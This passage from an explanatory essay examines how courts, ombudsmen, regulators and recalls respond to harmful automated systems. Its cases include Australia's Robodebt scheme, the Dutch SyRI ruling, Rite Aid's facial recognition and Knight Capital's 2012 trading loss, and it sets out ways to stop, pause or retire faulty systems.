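Keeping a useful system out of service also does harm, and the people it would have helped rarely find out. The Department of Veterans Affairs' REACH VET program uses health records to identify veterans at high risk of suicide so that clinicians can contact them. Langevin lists good reasons to watch it closely, including its explicit use of race and the chance that it misses people. But if the department had to switch it off because a document was unfinished, some veterans might not get a call, and they wouldn't know to complain.

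M-25-21 makes some allowance for this. The impact assessment must cover the effects of both using and not using the AI, and an agency can seek a waiver if compliance would make people less safe. A better rule might also vary the deadline with what the system does. A tool that only prompts someone to offer help could keep running for a few months while the agency finishes its tests, but a program that stops rent payments should be off until it has passed them.

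Compliance also costs a small vendor more in proportion to its size, because much of the documentation takes the same effort however many customers the vendor has. The European Union responded with simplified forms for smaller companies. Simpler paperwork is sensible, but the tests shouldn't be easier, because a small company's program can stop as many payments as a large one's.

Rules that apply only to software can also make an untested human process look like the safe choice. If a New York employer drops its screening tool to avoid an audit, it goes back to having recruiters read CVs, and Local Law 144 doesn't require anyone to calculate the recruiters' impact ratios.

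## What courts, watchdogs and regulators can order after harm

Tests and paperwork can't undo harm that has already happened. If the benefits office's program has cost the cleaner three months of rent money, she needs someone who can make the office act. Courts, watchdogs and regulators have very different powers.

An ombudsman can investigate a complaint and recommend that the office responsible pay compensation, but the office can decline. A court can declare an AI program unlawful and award damages, but only if somebody sues. A regulator can open a case itself and, within the limits of the law it enforces, order changes, impose a fine or ban the program. For products such as cars, a safety agency can make the manufacturer repair every unit sold. A public inquiry can't award compensation, but it can compel officials to hand over documents and answer questions, which may give a court the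 evidence it needs.

An ombudsman, a tribunal, the courts, a public inquiry and an anti-corruption commission have all examined Australia's Robodebt scheme. As of late 2026, its victims are still waiting for some of their compensation.

### How Robodebt created debts

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated process to reclaim welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. Catherine Holmes, a former judge, later investigated the scheme as head of a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with legal powers to demand evidence. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints her overview of what went wrong.

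Under Australian law, a person's benefit depended on what she earned each fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, had the income people reported each fortnight. The tax office had the income their employers reported, often only as a total for the year. Software compared the two, and where they differed, the department asked the person to explain the difference online. If she didn't reply, or simply confirmed the employer's total, the software spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given and treated the average as her actual income for each fortnight.

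Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in ten fortnights of full-time work and claims no benefit during that time. For the other 16 fortnights of the year she earns nothing and receives a benefit, and she reports all of this correctly. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight.

| | Ten fortnights in work | 16 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
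| Real income per fortnight | A$1,300 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight (13,000 / 26) | A$500 | A$500 |
| Correct cut to her benefit | No claim | A$0 |
| Cut implied by the average | No claim | A$200 |

The software would calculate that the department had overpaid her by A$200 in each of 16 fortnights, A$3,200 in total, and the department would add a 10 per cent penalty, even though she owes nothing. Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but people who claim benefits for part of a year often do so because their earnings have stopped.

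The department had compared its records with tax data for years, but had treated a mismatch only as a reason to look further. Staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and could ask employers for details. The new scheme was to cover 866,857 mismatches from three tax years with as little staff time as possible, so recipients had to find the evidence themselves. Some demands went back about five years, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Officials deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online. By late January 2017, 76 per cent (99,404) of the people who had been through the online system had debts based on averages.

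### Warnings before and after the launch

Several officials saw the flaw in Robodebt's central rule, which was plain from reading it. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law and policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. Human Services had also tested the method, and just over 95 per cent of the debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff reached by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

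A brief to ministers in February 2015 still noted that the plan would need a change in the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the following month didn't mention averaging and said the way officials assessed income would stay the same. The government expected the package containing the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. By Christmas the press was reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts, some of whom had first heard of them from a debt collector, and there were reports of a young man's suicide. In December the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community services, wrote to the minister explaining how averaging produced false debts. Ministers defended the scheme and attacked its critics in the media. Despite these warnings, the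 scheme ran for almost three more years.

### Why the watchdogs didn't stop it

In early 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman began an investigation into the scheme, including whether it was legal. Social Services held back the 2014 advice and gave him a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, who supported averaging "as a last resort". When he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed it over but said Human Services had since changed the process to give people a chance to correct the data. This was untrue, because the plan had always included that chance.

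Human Services also influenced the text of his report. Jason McNamara, a former senior official there, admitted in evidence that he had been trying to influence the Ombudsman (InDaily, *Robodebt officials 'co-wrote' Ombudsman's report*, 2022). The report, published in April 2017, listed many technical problems but concluded that the system calculated accurate debts from the information available. The department, which had paused the online system in January to make improvements, then resumed it. For the next two years ministers cited the report against journalists, academics and a Senate committee.

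The Ombudsman was misled, but this doesn't fully excuse him. Holmes thought the department's explanation made no sense even on its own terms, yet the Ombudsman chose not to question the legality of averaging in his report. An ombudsman can only recommend, so his main influence comes from what he publishes. The scheme's defenders could use this report, which made it worse for the people with false debts than no report at all.

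The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed individual decisions, often got the answer right, but each ruling helped only one person. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the tribunal was not satisfied in 431 cases that a debt was accurate, because the department had used averaging. In another 114, it accepted averaging in the circumstances. When Human Services lost, it corrected that person's debt and kept averaging other people's income. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, so later claimants couldn't cite them. The departments' own rules should have led them to consider appeals, which might have produced a more authoritative ruling, but Human Services mostly didn't pass the cases on.

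In 2018, one eventually prompted Social Services to ask the law firm Clayton Utz for an opinion. In its draft, the firm said that averaging tax data was not a permissible way to determine someone's entitlement. The department never had the draft finalised and didn't act on it.

### The court cases and the refunds

Two women challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, *Masterton*, government lawyers advised that averaging couldn't establish the debt. Human Services then recalculated it from other evidence as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. The move resembled the Swedish agency's withdrawal of its model during an inspection, and it might have worked if there hadn't been a second case.

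The government's lawyers had also suggested asking the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser. In September 2019 he advised that averages alone could not prove a debt. On 19 November the minister announced that the department would stop relying on averages alone. The government's settlement of the second case, *Amato*, became formal shortly afterwards, and the court declared that averaged income was not enough to satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. No judge had to decide a contested case, because the prospect of such a ruling was enough to make officials get the legal advice they had avoided for years.

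A class action began the same day. Before trial, the government promised to cancel the debts and refund what people had paid. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) reports that the government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them.

The first settlement added A$112 million, mostly in place of interest. After A$8.4 million in legal costs, this came to about A$260 for each of the roughly 394,000 people who qualified. Around 202,000 others got nothing because officials had calculated their debts from payslips or bank statements rather than averages.

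Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, declared a debt invalid where officials had relied solely on averaged tax data and had no evidence that the person's income was steady. The department may still use averages when it has such evidence, and may still automate its checks.

Murphy said that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable. But he saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to believe in "a stuff-up (even a massive one)" rather than a conspiracy.

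### What the Royal Commission added

After a change of government in 2022, Holmes's inquiry obtained more than 958,000 documents and questioned 115 witnesses. She found that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal", and that there had been dishonesty and collusion to hide its lack of a legal basis. Her inquiry couldn't award compensation, but it uncovered evidence that the claimants didn't have in 2021.

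Their lawyers used it to challenge the first settlement, and the government agreed to a second. In June 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) set aside the key 2021 orders and let the claimants add a claim for misfeasance in public office. To win that claim at trial, the claimants would have had to show that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. The government will pay another A$475 million in compensation, some of which can go to people who developed a psychiatric illness after a relative in the class action died.

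About 125,000 people have registered for the robodebt settlement, according to SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*. If all of them qualify, the average payment will be roughly A$3,500 after the company that funded the litigation takes its A$35 million. SBS puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. People can take a fixed payment between October 2026 and March 2027 or wait for an individual assessment, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Payments based on individual assessments should start in mid-2028, about 13 years after the scheme's first debts.

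The inquiry did less to punish individuals. Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, including Scott Morrison, who had approved the proposal's development as a minister and later became prime minister. The commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) clears four of them, including Morrison, and finds that two former officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled Social Services while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and Serena Wilson misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Prosecutors won't receive either case. Investigators can learn more by compelling answers, but a criminal court can't use the admissions they obtained here, and the remaining evidence is too weak.

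The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. Several would close the gaps that let the scheme continue. They would require agencies to help the Ombudsman's investigations, have significant tribunal decisions on social security published, and let independent experts examine the rules of automated systems. Progress on opening these rules to experts has been poor, judging by the Ombudsman's 2026 complaint about the secrecy of the aged care algorithm.

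### The Dutch ruling against SyRI

The people who challenged Robodebt in court could point to debts that were wrong. The Dutch groups that sued over SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare and tax fraud, had no comparable proof because the state kept how it worked secret.

SyRI let public bodies combine their records on things like work, taxes, benefits, debts and housing. The software compared people's data with a risk model and reported those who seemed worth investigating. Cities used it on particular neighbourhoods, mostly poor ones. In 2018 a coalition that included the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists and several privacy groups sued the state, and the trade union federation FNV joined the case.

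On 5 February 2020 the district court in The Hague held that the law behind SyRI breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a good reason for a state to interfere with private life, but the interference also has to be proportionate and include safeguards against abuse. The state hadn't disclosed the risk model or its indicators, so neither the judges nor the people SyRI selected could check how it made its selections. Those people also weren't automatically told that SyRI had reported them. The court saw a risk that the system would discriminate, and couldn't establish whether the state had dealt with that risk.

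The court therefore declared that the SyRI legislation had no binding force. The government didn't appeal, and SyRI ended in every city at once. Nobody received compensation, and the court didn't find that SyRI had wrongly flagged any particular person.

In the SyRI case, the court said that the state may use new technology to detect fraud if the law provides enough transparency and protection. It did not forbid the government to link databases or score people for fraud. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed another law on sharing data between public bodies, which opponents had nicknamed "Super SyRI". A court would have to decide in a new case whether that law's safeguards are sufficient.

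Agencies in Sweden and Britain have argued that they must keep their models secret so that fraudsters can't evade them. In The Hague this argument hurt the state's case, because a state that won't show how a system works can't easily prove that it is proportionate. Swedish and British courts don't have to follow a Dutch district court, but Article 8 applies in both countries, so anyone who sues there can use the same reasoning.

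### What it took to challenge Idaho's care formula

Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities, gave people with developmental disabilities in Idaho individual yearly budgets for support at home. The state set these budgets with a formula that used assessment results and past records to predict what each person's care should cost. Around 2011 many budgets fell, some by 20 or 30 per cent, and the state at first refused to reveal the formula, saying it was a trade secret.

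The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho sued in 2012, in a case called *K.W. v. Armstrong* that grew to cover about 4,000 people. The US Constitution requires due process when a state takes away benefits people are entitled to, so the plaintiffs had to show that the state's notices didn't explain the cuts well enough for anyone to contest them, and that the formula was so unreliable that it was arbitrary, not just that their budgets were too small. To do this, they had to get the formula and the data behind it, then have experts analyze both.

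The experts found basic faults in the formula. Richard Eppink, the plaintiffs' lawyer, told the ACLU in 2017 that the state had thrown out about two thirds of its historical records because of errors and gaps, and had built the formula on the rest. The state's own tests had also shown unexplained differences between regions. In March 2016 a federal judge ruled the formula unconstitutional. The parties settled the following year, and the state agreed to develop a new formula.

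The case therefore took four years to reach a ruling on a formula much simpler than most machine-learning models. No single claimant could sensibly have paid for it, because the lawyers and statisticians would have cost far more than the care she had lost. Reasonable legal costs in the Robodebt class action came to A$8.4 million, even though the government admitted during the case that the debts had no proper legal basis. Murphy doubted that a commercial funder would have backed that case then, and it went ahead because the law firm Gordon Legal agreed to work without pay unless it won. The right to sue over a faulty formula is of little use unless a charity, legal aid office or law firm will take that risk.

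But Idaho's claimants, unlike Robodebt's, had some protection during their case. The judge stopped the state from cutting their budgets until it could explain the cuts properly, and an appeal court upheld this in 2015, so most of the four years were less damaging than they would otherwise have been. Arkansas needed three years and a state court ruling to get rid of a comparable formula, as Johnson and colleagues describe.

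### Rite Aid and orders to delete models

A regulator can spare the people affected the cost of suing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, brought a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in December 2023. Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid had used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to look for people it suspected of past theft or other trouble. The system alerted staff when a camera image matched one in its database, and they might then follow or search the customer or call the police.

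According to the FTC's complaint, Rite Aid hadn't tested the accuracy of its facial recognition system, had filled the database with poor-quality pictures, and had sent staff thousands of false matches. One picture produced more than 900 alerts in five days at over 130 shops across the country, so they can't all have been correct. After another false match, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. False matches were more likely in areas where most residents were Black or Asian. Hardly any of these customers could have sued, because Rite Aid didn't tell them about the system.

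The FTC's order banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. The company also had to delete the pictures and any models it had built from them, and tell outside firms that had copies to do the same. It paid no fine over the system, because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first breach of the general law against unfair practices. The customers got no compensation. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and pointed out that it had stopped using the technology years earlier.

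Rite Aid closed its last shops in October 2025, so the ban will outlast the business. The ban is mainly useful to other retailers, who now know what the FTC considered unfair.

The FTC began ordering companies to delete models as well as data a few years before the Rite Aid case. In 2021 it found that Everalbum, a photo storage app, had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition without proper consent. The FTC made it delete the models along with the pictures. Otherwise, Everalbum could have kept the valuable technology it had made from them. In 2022 the FTC obtained a similar order against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that had collected children's data without their parents' permission.

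These orders are hard to check because a model is a file, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a copy survives or whether a newer model was built on the old one. The company typically confirms in writing that it has complied and keeps records that the FTC can demand later. A former employee may be the person most likely to reveal a violation. If the company breaks the order, the government can ask a court for a penalty of more than $50,000 per violation.

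The FTC's willingness to issue such orders is less certain under the Trump administration, which told it in the July 2025 AI Action Plan to review earlier orders that unduly burden AI innovation. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The order didn't involve deleting a model, so its cancellation isn't direct evidence about deletion orders, but it does show that an AI order may not last its full term. Some companies may therefore think it worth waiting for a friendlier commission.

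### Recalls by software update

Car regulators have a remedy that the FTC and most courts lack. When a car has a safety defect, American law requires the manufacturer to notify owners and fix it for free. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall, though manufacturers usually agree to one first. Manufacturers can often repair software defects over a mobile connection, without a garage visit.

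In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, after several cars using it hit stationary emergency vehicles. Autopilot steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States, because Autopilot's checks on the driver's attention might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla didn't agree with NHTSA's analysis, but it sent out an update that made the warnings more prominent, added checks and suspended drivers who repeatedly ignored them.

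The update reached most cars quickly, but it is unclear whether it worked. In April 2024 NHTSA closed its first investigation, which had linked foreseeable misuse of Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes, and opened a second into the update itself. Updated cars had continued to crash, and the agency was concerned by its tests of some of them. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the update and that drivers could easily reverse that part. Drivers who like to look at their phones while the car steers are unlikely to choose stricter monitoring, and more reminders do not necessarily make drivers pay more attention.

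In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot and ordered it to pay about $243 million. That December, California's Department of Motor Vehicles upheld a finding that the name "Autopilot" was misleading, and the following month Tesla stopped including the feature in new cars in the United States. Neither the verdict nor the ruling changed the software in cars already on the road.

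Waymo's driverless taxis had a defect that was easier to define. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop sign out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around one, and the school district in Austin, Texas, counted about 20 violations by Waymo cars in a few months. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Waymo updated its software in November, and in December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

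The violations in Austin continued. The district could show this because its buses carry cameras that record passing cars, whether or not anybody complains. The footage was a better check on the remedy than the manufacturer's assurance, and cheaper than a test track. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them, opened its own inquiry.

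The district had earlier asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads near schools while children were getting on and off buses, and Waymo had declined. Such a limit would have been crude, but it would have protected the children even if nobody understood why the software failed. A recall obliges the manufacturer to supply a remedy, but it doesn't necessarily keep the vehicle off the road until someone has shown that the remedy works.

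### Speed, reach and remedy

| Case | Time taken | Whom the result covered | What it gave them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Ombudsman | About three months | Everyone in the scheme | Nothing, and the online system resumed |
| Robodebt, Federal Court | Over four years from the first debts | About 433,000 people | Cancelled debts and refunds, then compensation |
| SyRI | About two years from lawsuit to ruling | Everyone SyRI could have scored | An end to the system, but no payments |
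| Idaho | Four years from lawsuit to ruling | About 4,000 people | Protection during the case and a promised new formula |
| Rite Aid | Over three years after use stopped | One company's customers | Deletion of their pictures |
| Tesla | 28 months from investigation to recall | About two million cars | An update that NHTSA doubted |
| Waymo | About two months from investigation to recall | 3,067 vehicles | An update, after which violations continued |

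The quickest results were among the least reliable. The Ombudsman finished in three months because he accepted what officials told him, and Waymo's first update was quick but incomplete. A quick result is useful only if someone then checks the outcome, as was done in Austin using bus cameras.

A slow ruling is most useful when money can repair much of the damage and the ruling covers everyone affected. Robodebt's refunds came years late, but they reached hundreds of thousands of people who would never have brought a case themselves. A ruling can also be useful after a system is no longer in use, if other agencies want to build something similar. A Dutch court rejected SyRI, so the government now has to explain how any successor differs from it.

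Late compensation helps someone who went without care much less, and it does nothing for the people who died. In those cases the most useful order is a temporary one, like the Idaho judge's, because it can be issued before anyone has decided whether the system is lawful. In January 2017 Human Services could have stopped collecting averaged debts while the Ombudsman investigated. If the debts had turned out to be valid, the government would have received the money some months later.

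## Taking a faulty system out of use

An organisation can usually switch off its own software whenever it wants to. Human Services, for example, didn't need a court's permission to stop collecting averaged debts in 2017. But an organisation may notice the fault too late, or find that it has no other way to do the work. The preparation it needs depends on the kind of stop.

### Emergency stops, pauses, rollbacks and decommissioning

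An emergency stop halts a system within seconds or minutes, before anyone knows what is wrong. A pause is a longer but temporary halt, usually while someone investigates or makes repairs. A rollback puts an earlier version back into service. Decommissioning ends the system's use permanently, and the owner must then decide what happens to its data, its past decisions and the work it did.

| What must exist beforehand | Emergency stop | Pause | Rollback | Decommissioning |
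|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop condition | An automatic limit on what the system puts out | An error rate or pattern of complaints that starts an investigation | A test that the new version fails and the old one passed | A performance target with a deadline |
| Person with authority | Whoever is on duty, without asking | The manager of the service | The technical team, with the manager's agreement | The head of the organisation, a minister or a council |
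| Working substitute | Often none, if the work can safely wait a few hours | Staff who can do the work by hand for months | A saved version that still suits today's data | A permanent replacement with its own budget |
| Contract terms | A right to disconnect without penalty | A right to suspend the service and the fees | A duty on the vendor to keep old versions | An exit clause and a handover of data |
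| Records | Everything the system sent out since the fault began | Everyone it scored in the period under investigation | Which version handled each case | Everyone it harmed, with enough detail to redo the decision |

A stop condition works best as a number chosen in advance. The benefits office's program normally flags 65 claims in every 1,000. A batch of 1,000 might contain 50 or 80 flags by chance, but more than 100 would be very unlikely unless something had changed. The office could therefore have the software hold back all letters whenever a batch passes 100 flags, until a person has looked at it. The cause may be harmless, such as a factory closure that changed many people's incomes at once, in which case the office has lost only a morning's time.

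That limit would never help the hospital cleaner, though, because the program has flagged too many shift workers since its first day, so its output looks normal. Finding that kind of fault requires the slower comparison between groups, which might lead to a pause.

Organisations can easily neglect the records, which seem useless until something goes wrong. If the office doesn't log which version scored each claim, it can roll back a bad update in an hour and still not know whose payments the update stopped.

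### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault that lasted 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the loss to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. Its servers still held an old feature called Power Peg, which had once relied on a counter to stop it when the customer's order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never retested Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg, and reused the marker that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last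 one, and nobody checked the work.

When the market opened, marked orders reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which kept trading because it had no working counter. It made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders, leaving Knight with billions of dollars' worth of shares that no customer had ordered.

Staff could have noticed the problem before the market opened, because from about 8 a.m. a Knight system sent 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and people generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building in an account with a limit of $2 million. The limit wasn't connected to anything that could block an order, and the monitoring screen didn't display it. Knight had no procedure for halting the router and no guidance on when to disconnect it from the market, so its engineers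 looked for the fault while the router kept trading.

They then rolled back the seven servers that were working properly, replacing the new code with the old. But the incoming orders still carried the marker, which the old code treated as an instruction to run Power Peg. This spread the fault to those servers too.

A rollback is safe only if the old version can correctly handle the data now coming in. If the government has changed benefit rates since last year, a benefits office that goes back to last year's program will get claims wrong, even if the program worked well then. Knight's engineers could have discovered this problem without time pressure if they had disconnected the router first.

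The loss was about $10 million a minute. If it had built up evenly, which is a rough assumption, cutting the connection after five minutes would have saved Knight around $400 million. Knight knew how to build such a stop, because one of its trading groups already had automatic shutdowns for some of its strategies. It had also had a warning the previous October, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that desk's system without asking whether its other systems also lacked limits. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay a $12 million penalty.

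Knight's router did one narrow job, and anyone watching the account could see within minutes that something was badly wrong. Knight still couldn't stop it in time, so even a narrow system with visible errors needs a prepared way to stop it. Most of the systems that public bodies use work much more slowly than a stock market. The benefits office has days before a wrongly stopped payment leads to missed rent. For an office like that, the harder problem is getting someone to decide to pause the system.

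### Counting the systems that ended

The fullest count of abandoned public systems is in *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a report from the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University. It identified 61 automated decision systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. They stopped 31 after putting them into use, nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 cases were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, many on facial recognition, although some of the police forces concerned may already have tried it.

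The researchers recorded every factor that seemed to influence each decision, on average more than two per system.

| Factor in the decision | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Officials' doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Officials' concerns about privacy, fairness or discrimination | 13 |
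| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| The supplier withdrew the system | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

Officials doubted the system's effectiveness more than twice as often as they worried about privacy or fairness. In August 2020 The Next Web (2020) reported the Guardian's finding that about 20 British councils had stopped using software that scored benefit claims for the risk of fraud. One council had found that the software kept flagging low-risk claims as high-risk, and another that it made no difference to the council's work. The German state of Baden-Württemberg ended a predictive policing system after a trial of about four years. It had arranged in advance for an independent review to judge whether the system was worth keeping, which is close to a proper stop condition.

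Outside pressure was common among the 31 systems that ended after going into use. Critical media coverage preceded or accompanied 17 of those endings, and 18 resulted from a government review or a legal challenge. Some systems may belong to both groups. Courts played a smaller part than the table suggests, because nine of the 19 legal actions were bans passed by city councils. The other ten were legal challenges, and eight of them succeeded.

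These figures don't show how often pressure works, because Redden and colleagues counted only systems that ended. Publicity would look very powerful if reporters had criticised 20 systems in use and 17 of them ended, but weak if they had criticised 200. The researchers asked experts for examples and looked through media reports, government documents and websites, so they were more likely to find a cancellation that had made the news than one that an agency carried out quietly. They finished searching in September 2020, so their count leaves out Smart Check, MyCity, the Swedish parental benefit model and the handful of systems that American agencies retired under M-25-21, which all ended later.

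Johnson and colleagues started from campaigns instead in *The Fall of an Algorithm*. Of the 40 systems they studied, 24 had ended in at least one place by the time they wrote and 16 were still in use, which allows some comparison between success and failure. But 24 out of 40 is not a reliable estimate of a campaign's chance of winning, because they chose cases with plenty of public documents.

They describe six phases, though a case can skip some or go back to an earlier one:

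1. Discovery: outsiders learn that the system exists, or that it does harm.
2. Diagnosis: they gather evidence, for example by testing it or requesting documents.
3. Dissemination: they spread the evidence through the press, protests or social media.
4. Dialogue: the owner denies the problem, accepts it or argues about it.
5. Decision: the owner, a court or a legislature decides whether to repair, keep or abandon the system.
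6. Death: the owner winds it down, and people seek redress for what it did.

The early phases can take years, while the later ones can take only days. Oregon's human services department had been working for four years on a pilot that predicted child maltreatment when the Associated Press published a story about such tools. A US senator then asked about racial bias, and the department decided to stop within two weeks of the story.

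As in Oregon, owners chose to retire most of the systems themselves. When courts or regulators forced the decision, it took much longer, often several years. This is partly because litigation is slow, and partly because owners who give way quickly never reach a judgment, so judges see mostly those who were going to resist anyway. New legislation banning a type of system tended to work faster than a lawsuit under an old law. Consumer products also ended sooner than systems that agencies used on people who didn't know about them, and stand-alone chatbots ended sooner than software that other processes relied on.

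*To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) points out that earlier work on campaigns covered only systems that people wanted gone because of harm. Chappidi and Singh reviewed about 160 academic and other sources, then collected cases from a database of AI incidents and a survey of practitioners, including projects that never reached the public. They group the reasons for abandoning a system into ethical concerns, feedback from the people involved, technical difficulties, changes within the organisation, lack of resources, and legal worries, and many of the reasons they found had nothing to do with ethics.

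This fits the councils that dropped software because it made no difference, and New York, where a budget gap helped to end MyCity. Critics of a harmful system may have a better chance of getting it withdrawn by showing that it doesn't work or costs too much than by showing that it is unfair. Those arguments are less likely to help people harmed by a system that saves its owner money.

### Horizon and the reasons for keeping a faulty system

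The UK's Post Office has had unusually strong reasons to get rid of Horizon, the accounting software in its branches. Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied from 1999, isn't AI, but its errors made it look as though money was missing. The Post Office made thousands of the people who ran its branches pay for losses that had never happened, and about 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted. Some went to prison and some killed themselves. By 30 September 2026, about 14,000 people had received more than £1.7 billion in compensation, according to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*.

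The magazine Computer Weekly first reported the problem in 2009. In late 2026, branches still run on Horizon.

The Post Office has been trying to replace Horizon for some time, and first tried to build a new system itself. According to a Post Office notice from March 2025, serious delays to that project became apparent in October 2023, too late for another supplier to have a new system ready before Fujitsu's contract ran out in March 2025. The Post Office extended the contract by a year. It then gave up on the in-house project, as TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system* reported, and turned to outside suppliers. The Post Office's *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement*, a notice from November 2025, extends Fujitsu's contract again, to March 2027, and warns that another six to twelve months may be necessary. The BBC's *Post Office Horizon IT contract extended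 for another year* cites sources who thought it could run until 2028.

In 2026 the Post Office hired the firms that will run and replace Horizon. Accenture is to take over Horizon from Fujitsu before the system is retired, and to build part of its replacement, under a contract that Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* puts at £322.8 million. OneView Commerce (2026) announced in August that it had signed a £141 million contract for the new tills. Branches will move to the new system in phases, and the Post Office's *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme* says that nothing changes for them immediately.

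Horizon's continued use shows how dependent an organisation can become on a supplier. It doesn't mean that the old errors continue at the old rate, because the software in branches today isn't the version from 1999. The November notice describes Horizon as five systems in one, covering areas such as banking, post and government services, and written in outdated programming languages, so that another firm couldn't simply take it over. This is the entrenchment that Collingridge warned about. The contract was worth about £847 million at the start and is now worth about £2.48 billion, allowing for inflation. Procurement rules let the Post Office extend it without a competition if the addition is worth less than half of the original contract. The test applies to each extension separately, so each one passes easily, and the latest comes to 4.8 per cent.

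A contract can also tie a public body to a system that never worked. Indiana hired IBM to automate decisions on food stamps, Medicaid and other benefits, and thousands of people wrongly lost them. Redden and colleagues report that the company still expected the state to honour the agreement, and the two sued each other.

Sunk cost is another common explanation for keeping a bad system. A sunk cost is money already spent that can't be recovered, so it shouldn't affect what the owner does next, though it often does. The Post Office's notices use the phrase differently, to mean the cost of leaving the contract and of running two systems side by side. Those costs are still to come, and an organisation is right to weigh them. But the Post Office made them larger than necessary by insisting for years on software built specially for it, and it is now buying a standard product instead.

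Owners may also have lost the ability to do the work without the software. When a court in Arkansas ruled against the state's formula for home care, officials scrambled to set up a new process and train people to assess patients. Johnson and colleagues advise owners to plan and budget for a back-up from the start, and to let as few other processes as possible depend on the system. Without a back-up, the benefits office would have to let the program keep sending letters for the months it took to recruit and train a new team.

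An owner who fears liability has a reason to deny the fault as well as keep the system. The Post Office had prosecuted people using Horizon's figures, so admitting that the figures were unreliable would have cast doubt on its own convictions. Its contract with Fujitsu still included support for prosecutions until the extension it agreed in November 2024. Human Services had a similar motive to avoid legal advice on Robodebt, because the advice might have led to refunds.

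A faulty system may be too useful to remove at once, but its owner can often stop the most harmful use of its results. The Post Office has more than 11,500 branches, where customers draw cash, pay bills and collect benefits, so switching Horizon off overnight would have hurt people who depend on those services. This was a fair reason to keep the system running, but it didn't justify treating Horizon's figures as proof of theft. In 2009, the Post Office could have stopped demanding money and bringing prosecutions on Horizon's evidence without disconnecting any branches.

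### What the stop leaves behind

In 2020 the pandemic prevented exams in England, and the government told Ofqual, the exams regulator, to find another way to grade pupils. Teachers gave each pupil a grade and ranked the class. For most classes, Ofqual's model then replaced the teachers' grades with grades predicted from the school's past results, assigned in rank order. If the school's record implied one A and four Bs in chemistry, the top-ranked pupil got the A and the second got a B, even if both had done A-grade work.

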